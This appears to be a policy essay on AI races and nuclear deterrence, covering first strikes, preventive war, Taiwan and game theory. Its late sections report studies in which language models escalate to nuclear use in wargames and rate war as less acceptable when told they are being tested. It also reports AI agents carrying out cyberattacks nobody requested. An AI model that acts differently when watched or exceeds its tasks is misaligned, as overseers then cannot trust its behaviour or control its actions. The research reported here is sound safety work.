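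Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as the facts. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants' views about the advantage of reaching AGI first influenced how seriously they considered responses that could help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. A wrong judgment might provoke an unnecessary attack or leave a country unprepared for a real threat.

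A government can combine parts of different plans. It could protect hospitals, power grids and its nuclear forces while leaving its most advanced AI projects open to inspection. That would make the country harder to defeat without making its AI programme look like a secret bid for dominance. Delaney also recommends research on verification and alignment to both supporters and opponents of MAIM. Neither kind of research would require a government to decide in advance whether it would ever attack a rival's data centres.

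## Would superintelligence overcome nuclear deterrence?

If China fell years behind in AI but could still destroy American cities, the United States could not safely invade it or overthrow its government. China would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to strike first. The same would be true of the United States if China won. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) concludes that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves deterrence intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect grave danger whoever wins, because countries will take huge risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

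Plans for AI depend on whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's case for racing assumes that it could fail, while Mazarr's plan for resilience assumes that it would survive.

James Fearon, whose theory of war underlies much of this debate, defends nuclear deterrence in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

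A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are very high. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, for example. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States kept its nuclear deterrent after losing the AI race, it could still protect its own territory but probably could not stop China from expanding in the South China Sea.

An attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying the enemy's weapons before launch, shooting them down afterwards, or blocking the launch order.

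### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the biggest obstacle to what strategists call a splendid first strike, an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint clues such as sonar signals, small magnetic disturbances and satellite images of surface wakes.

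Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that he thinks searching even part of the ocean for submarines would take an enormous number of underwater drones, some of them in waters the defender could patrol. The defender could also jam the sensors, use decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could even put missile submarines in large lakes. Missing just one submarine could be a disaster for the attacker, because it might carry as many as 200 warheads.

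Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI could search satellite images for them much faster than human analysts can, and photographs from military parades could help train it. The attacker would then have a smaller area to bombard. Lalwani points out that the defender has cheap ways to respond, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers, and moving the real ones at night or under cloud. A country doesn't need advanced AI to do any of these things.

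The attacker also has to succeed against every weapon at almost the same time. Suppose a country has 60 submarines and mobile launchers, and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the enemy has about a 55% chance of destroying all 60. At 99.9% each, the chance rises to 94%. An attacker would therefore need to be well over 99% reliable against each weapon, and a single good decoy design could cause many failures at once.

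AI could also help the defender hide its weapons. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, suggests that AI could insert fake images into satellite feeds or direct underwater drones that imitate submarines. Each side would keep adapting to the other, so a lead in finding weapons might be brief and hard to recognise.

### Shooting down what is left

A missile launched from Russia or China takes roughly half an hour to reach the United States. In that time a missile defence has to track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. AI could help with all of this, but the attacker would still have a cost advantage, because decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could stop North Korea's long-range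 missiles but not Russia's.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that deterrence can last, but it is also sceptical about missile defence. It estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile, because it could not know where the missile would be launched. Rivals would also have years to respond while the system was being built.

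Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon adds that a country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs.

A first strike would leave fewer missiles for missile defence to stop, so the two together are more dangerous than either alone. If a country had 300 missiles and a first strike destroyed 95% of them, 15 would be left. A defence that stopped 80% of those would let three through.

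Three missiles that survived a first strike could kill millions of people. Many academics think no sane leader would accept such losses, and so deterrence would still work. Supporters of "damage limitation", long the official American approach, think there is a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, AI could weaken deterrence even if a first strike would miss some missiles.

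### Cutting off the order to launch

An attacker could also target the satellites, radars, command posts and communications that a government needs to retaliate. The American system has more than 150 parts. AI might help find mobile command posts, but some bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew exactly where they were.

Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to weaken deterrence through cyberattacks, though he finds this the hardest danger to assess. Governments can disconnect critical computers from outside networks, keep several independent ways to send orders, and use AI to find their own weaknesses. An attacker can't test its methods on the real system without risking discovery, and the target could mistake a test for the start of a nuclear war. Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation, although the delay could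 give the attacker time to find more of the target's weapons.

Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Cold War system designed to allow retaliation after an attack on its leadership. An attack on command systems might therefore trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

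### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to give any country high confidence in a disarming strike against well-protected nuclear forces. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real enemy. AI could run better simulations, but without real attacks to compare them with, it would be hard to know whether the simulations were accurate.

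He also complains that whenever someone suggests a countermeasure, people imagine that AGI has whatever power would defeat it. He compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, it would make no sense to race for it, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. He does accept one serious exception, which is that AI might be able to brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. He isn't sure what anyone could do in that case.

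Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion but put more weight on speed. They think deterrence will probably survive if countries have time to adapt, but might not survive a very fast AI takeoff. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that even an extremely advanced computer might be unable to solve some of the problems involved in finding every weapon.

Fearon argues persuasively that a perfect first strike would be difficult. His argument is weaker if a country discovers a new way to find submarines or disrupt launches and uses it before its rival can respond, because most of his countermeasures take time to build and a government can't prepare for a danger it doesn't know about.

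### The case that deterrence would only buy time

By contrast, Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, according to Goldstein and Salib. The winner might then become the only nuclear power and dictate terms to everyone else.

Goldstein and Salib think nuclear deterrence could survive superintelligence, but they are unsure. Nuclear weapons use old technology and are not connected to networks that an enemy could easily hack. Physics also limits how well sensors can detect submarines through moving seawater. But the systems that carry launch orders might be vulnerable, and people have often underestimated what AI will be able to do.

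*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a more detailed case against relying on deterrence. It argues that the nuclear balance survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, both sides would have been strongly tempted to attack. Rapid AI progress could create a similar gap. A country's nuclear weapons would then give it time to build better protection, but it could make little use of that time without advanced AI of its own.

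The essay's answer depends on the country. It argues that the United States could "probably not" overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has many more warheads but little ability to compete in AI, so its economy and armed forces might become obsolete. The essay compares this with the Soviet Union, which collapsed without losing a war to the United States. Countries with small nuclear forces would be even more vulnerable.

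A leading country might also avoid a first strike and make a series of small demands, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. Its rival could slowly lose influence without finding the right moment to resist. But the leader could misjudge how much its rival would tolerate, and economic pressure has rarely forced nuclear powers to give up things they care about. This strategy seems more likely to achieve dominance over Russia or North Korea than over China.

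Fearon and one of his more pessimistic opponents largely agree about the rivalry between the United States and China, which is central to this debate. Neither expects the United States to be able to disarm China reliably. A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival with advanced AI therefore looks unlikely, although nobody can rule it out if AI progress is extremely fast.

### Capability, confidence and belief

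Even if a disarming strike were technically possible, leaders might not be willing to order one. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with a stated certainty of 100 percent. Acting on the report would mean launching hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a prediction that nobody could test. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war or look like aggressors. Fearon therefore thinks a planned first strike would be unlikely even if AI improved its chances of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

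A good record in science or business would be weak evidence that an AI could see through an enemy's decoys, though leaders might come to trust it more because of that record.

A rival could also fear a disarming strike that was impossible or that nobody intended to order. In the earlier example of a very destructive war, fighting today was worth minus 20 to B, while a peace that left it with nothing was worth zero. Suppose B now fears that A will soon be able to disarm it and take away its independence, a loss B values at 100. If B thinks the chance of this is more than 20%, waiting is worth less than minus 20, so fighting now is better for B. This is true even if A could not or would not disarm B, unless B knows that.

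Mueller argues in his chapter of the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Brundage warns in the same collection that a country might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

False fears could make the world more dangerous even if nobody chose to attack. A frightened government might build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers launch them, or set up a system that retaliates automatically. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such steps make retaliation more certain but also make accidental war more likely.

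These fears would be hard to calm by showing that the ability did not exist. Rivals could see a vast network of ocean sensors, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how the United States analysed data it already had. Even after American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, some American officials doubted the evidence. According to the Modern War Institute essay, probably nothing comparable will reveal the arrival of superintelligence. The essay adds that uncertainty could sometimes help keep the peace, because a leader who doubts that a first strike would work has less reason to try one.

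### How fast a lead could grow

Winter-Levy argues that the greatest danger comes when one country's technology improves faster than its rival can adapt. At times between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all, but the example shows that a deterrent can temporarily weaken.

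AI progress has recently sped up at one leading company, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

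METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the pace of AI progress has doubled, a country that needs three years to improve its nuclear defences would face six years of progress at the old pace in that time.

A foreign government might also miss some of the change. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) argues that the acceleration in AI R&D is clear only when the figures include models Anthropic has not released. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) report that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to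 measure.

The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas an attacker might not learn that it had missed a submarine until the submarine fired.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR did not measure how quickly any country could turn AI progress into sensors, interceptors or a working attack plan. Faster progress at Anthropic also does not show that the United States is pulling away from China, since Chinese companies may be speeding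 up too.

### A discovery with military implications

Recent work on cryptography, the mathematics used to protect information, shows how AI could produce a strategically sensitive discovery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anyone can easily verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, but nobody could check a plan for a nuclear first strike that way.

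Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced more serious findings in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the details. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent.

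The findings matter to the nuclear debate because Fearon suggests protecting command links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. AI could weaken some forms of encryption, but it could not work out a truly random code that remained secret and was never reused. The companies' announcements do not show that anyone can break into a nuclear command system.

The case does show how a temporary weakness could arise. The companies knew about the problem before the public did, and they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography until the first half of 2027. But two companies made such discoveries separately, so an American lead in this area might not last long. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

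People also reacted before they could judge the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the US government's main code-breaking agency, disputed claims that it had asked the companies to pause their research. A rival government deciding whether its nuclear forces were safe would face the same confusion with far more at stake. Publishing details of the weaknesses would help it judge the danger, but would also help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

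## How an AI race could lead to war

A government that feared a rival's AI might launch a preventive war to stop the rival from finishing it. It might also put its forces on alert and hand more decisions to machines, and so end up in a war that nobody had planned. History provides some evidence about when leaders choose preventive war. There is less evidence about how AI could lead to an unplanned one, although researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in simulated crises.

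### Why a government might attack

Delaney applies Fearon's commitment problem to superintelligence. He thinks a country that built it alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. With that advantage, the country would no longer need the trade and military partners that countries risk losing when they break a treaty, so its rivals could rely only on its goodwill. They might therefore have a self-interested reason to go to war before it finished building superintelligence.

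Delaney stresses that the leading country's rivals would fear what it might do with superintelligence. If it could guarantee that it would leave them alone and share the new wealth, they would do much better to wait than to risk a nuclear war. He suggests that reliable lie detection might one day show whether political leaders meant to keep a treaty. A superintelligence might also refuse to help its own country overpower others.

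But honest intentions can change, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the "type shift" problem. New leaders take office, and gaining great power may change current leaders. Voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country benefited.

Secrecy makes matters worse. Satellites can show how big a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs, and governments will know even less if companies stop releasing their best models. Delaney thinks openness would probably reduce the risk of war, though he admits that learning the truth might frighten a government more.

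A rival would have to believe several things for an attack to make sense. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists three that the rival might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival gives each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If losing its independence would do the rival 100 units of harm and attacking would do it 20, it should wait, because the expected harm from waiting is only 12.5 units.

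If the rival gives each a 70% chance, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 34, so an attack that was certain to work would justify a loss of 20. An attack with a 50% chance of working would reduce the expected loss by about 17, so the rival should still wait. Delaney's argument is therefore logically sound, but it applies only if a government is confident about the danger and about its ability to stop it.

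### Why it might decide not to

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios for how an AI race could lead to war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

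The framework has four parts, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the revised version. Leaders would consider how the balance of power was likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway. The pressure to attack would be greatest if they expected AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages that arrived quickly and lasted. If AI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging country would have time to catch up.

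These conditions help explain the low estimate. Leaders would have to think both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of a deadly enemy and that they could stop it by force without starting a general war. Such a war might destroy their country just as surely as losing the race would.

Chinese leaders might not want to stop an American project. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that they might let the United States reach AGI first, steal what they could, and trust China to put the technology to better use. An attack would then destroy research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. However, according to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

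Burdette and Demelash also concluded that a country was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know what the technology could do, while a country that was behind would have to act on a forecast. The country with AGI might also have better weapons for stopping others from getting it. If this is right, winning the race might not bring peace, because the winner would have to decide whether to let its rivals catch up. American analysts have already begun to discuss strikes on Chinese data centres and the risk that these would start a general war.

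*Demonstrating Restraint* puts Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of expert opinion on the risk of preventive conflict, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since a leader who understands how powerful AI could be might take its dangers more seriously but might also be more willing to attack. Faster AI progress since 2025 makes a sudden shift in power easier to imagine, but it has not made war against a nuclear power any less dangerous.

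The risk of smaller attacks could be high even if the risk of war is low. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, the assassination of researchers and missile strikes as possible methods. Some of these cost very little, so a government might try them even if they would probably fail. But its rival might regard even a small attack as serious.

### What leaders did about nuclear rivals

No country has yet gone to war to stop another's AGI, but several have considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme.

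From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some American officers and scientists wanted to use them, or threaten to, before the Soviet Union caught up. President Truman refused. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and military planners doubted that bombing would stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Many officials also found a surprise attack repugnant. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, so a president who had planned to strike at the last moment would have waited too long.

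The Kennedy administration next considered stopping China from getting nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials then studied air strikes and sabotage, but a State Department analysis concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later, and the United States and China did not go to war over it.

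Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. The Israeli government believed that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make bombs and that attacking it after it started up would spread radiation. The UN Security Council condemned the raid. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little in return, but it then began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam more determined to get one.

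The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a closer parallel to the rivalry between the United States and China, because both sides had nuclear weapons. When American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, but the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Americans did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which it might have used against an invasion.

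The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1969, after border clashes with China. Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first nuclear bomb five years earlier and had only a small arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

In these cases, the only country that attacked was the one whose target had no nuclear weapons and little ability to hit back. This supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. But the cases are few, and the leaders who held back had several reasons. Johnson's advisers also thought they could live with a nuclear-armed China. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would not have that reason for restraint.

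Nuclear weapons do not deter every limited attack. In 2025 Ukrainian drones struck Russian bombers designed to carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries were already at war, so Ukraine did not risk starting one. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. Data centres are already military targets, though nobody has openly bombed one inside a country with nuclear weapons to slow down its AI.

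### Why Taiwan matters

Taiwan is where an AI race is most likely to become entangled with an older dispute. The Chinese government claims the island as part of China and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells weapons to Taiwan and has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend the island. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI.

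China could change the AI race by stopping production at TSMC's factories in Taiwan, even without capturing them. Suppose the United States adds 100 units of AI computing power a year and China adds 20, and Taiwan's factories supply 80 of the American units but only 5 of the Chinese ones. If a blockade or bombing stopped production, the United States would add 20 units a year and China 15. China would lose 5 units a year, but the gap between the two countries' annual additions would shrink from 80 units to 5. American export controls make stopping production more tempting for China, as Hendrycks has warned.

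Capturing working factories would be much harder. They depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and thousands of skilled engineers, and someone could disable the equipment before Chinese troops arrived. China also buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and a war would severely damage its trade. AI alone is therefore unlikely to make China invade. But it could affect the timing if Chinese leaders already wanted to take the island and feared that American AI would soon make that impossible.

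The more chips the United States makes at home, the less China could gain this way, but Americans might also see less reason to defend Taiwan.

Even if a war over Taiwan began for reasons unrelated to AI, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its opponent or force it to give in, as Mueller notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. President Johnson's advisers took a similar view of China's nuclear sites in 1964. They rejected an unprovoked attack but planned to reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting for another reason.

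### A crisis that gets out of hand

Mueller says there is strong historical evidence that countries do not start wars by accident. Someone has to decide to fight. But leaders can make that decision because of a mistake, or because earlier steps have left them with only bad options.

The Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped small practice charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy did not retaliate, and he and Khrushchev reached a deal within a day. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race to automate warfare would leave future leaders less time to think than Kennedy and Khrushchev had.

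In a crisis, a government might rely on AI to assess whether an attack was coming. Leaders could easily trust a system too much because it sounded accurate. Suppose a warning system raises the alarm in 99% of real attacks and in only 1% of cases when there is no attack. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000, only about 1% of alarms would be real. Even during a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100, half of all alarms would be false.

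In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. An AI might have reached the same conclusion, perhaps faster. But nobody can train an AI on many real nuclear attacks, and enemies might trick it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI short of superintelligence may miss things people understand intuitively. They cite the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne's argument that a machine built to assume perfectly rational opponents might have made mistakes during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

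Automated responses could escalate a small incident before anyone understood it. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that some analysts fear "flash wars", in which military systems would react to one another in the same way. If one country's drones automatically jammed any radar that tracked them, and another's air defences treated jamming as the start of an attack, the two countries could be exchanging fire within seconds even though each system worked as designed. No common authority could order both sides to stop, the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

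AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. This is probably right about an AI launching nuclear weapons by itself, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. The more immediate danger is that AI would influence what those humans believe, or start a conventional fight that they then have to end.

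Cyberattacks create a further problem because it can be hard to tell who is responsible. Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues that pointed to North Korea, and Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Investigators needed time that leaders in a fast-moving crisis might not have. AI agents could make this worse. Amodei has pointed out that OpenAI's agents have already carried out cyberattacks that no one asked for. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese leaders might find it hard to believe that nobody had ordered it.

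An undiscovered cyberattack could be just as dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which is another case of Fearon's private information problem.

### AI systems in simulated crises

Several experiments have put language models in the position of national leaders or their advisers. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries. Most escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China wargame.

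In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do, and then secretly chose their actual moves, which took place at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen.

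Both sides made nuclear threats or raised their nuclear alert in 95% of the games. Models also often used nuclear weapons, mostly tactical ones, which are for use on or near the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached at least a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
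| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any of them made was to return to the starting position.

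Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every match against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won most of its matches. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios. In the games about a rising and a declining power, models always produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. They may have learned this reasoning from the extensive writing on preventive war.

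In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and making a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

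The rates differ partly because Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. Payne's rates are still much higher than that, probably because his models faced opponents that kept escalating.

Models in the larger study were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although this may partly reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear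 strike much less often when they reason in Japanese.

A model may also be more cautious when it is told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when he added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of winning had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models before he added the sentence, and civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 of them afterward.

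### How much the simulations show

These experiments cannot show how likely the United States and China are to fight. A language model has no family to protect, does not answer to voters or generals, and will not die in a war it starts. Payne's games always had a winner, and his instructions described one side's leader as a risk-taker. Both probably encouraged escalation. Developers have also released newer versions of all three models he tested.

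Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so nobody knows whether people would have been more careful. In a small follow-up test, they let models reject all the listed options, and models did so in 12 of 64 escalation cases, often to suggest a mix of diplomacy and pressure. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with people, but the people were business students rather than heads of government.

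The results are more useful as evidence about the advice leaders might receive. A president who asked an AI system about a crisis on Monday might get a different answer on Tuesday, even if nothing had changed. A system that seemed cautious in safety tests might also be less cautious in a real crisis. The danger would be greatest if officials saw one confident answer and did not know how much it depended on chance or on how they had worded the question.

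### Ways AI could calm a crisis

AI could also give leaders better information. CSIS argues that a state that can process more information is more likely to notice both risks and opportunities, and criticizes most writing about military AI for concentrating on the dangers. An AI might detect that an alarming radar signal matched a known fault, or that troop movements resembled last year's exercise. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgment. It might even help countries make binding commitments, which would address Delaney's main worry.

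Some of these benefits would require little trust between rivals. A government could use AI to check its own alarms, look for innocent explanations and translate messages quickly, while requiring people to approve any use of force. It could use the time saved to think rather than to respond sooner. Both sides would be safer if its rival did the same, but neither would have to wait for the other to start.

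But understanding a crisis does not always lead to restraint. In one of Payne's games, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched a large nuclear campaign to avoid looking weak. Human leaders have made the same kind of mistake. An AI adviser would be most useful if it could show them how to back down without losing what they cared about.

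## Do rivals gain more from racing or from restraint?

A government that held back its AI might lower the risk of war, or it might let a rival that kept going become dominant. The result depends on what the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Researchers study such problems with game theory. They give each outcome a number, called a payoff, for how much a state values it, and look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither state would want to change alone.

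### Two games that differ in one number

The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Against racing to AGI* presents the following case for racing before rejecting it. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and China is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

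To turn this into a trust dilemma, it is enough to lower the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 2.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone is now worth less than joint restraint, so joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria, and which one results depends on what each state expects the other to do. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better only if *q* is above 50%.

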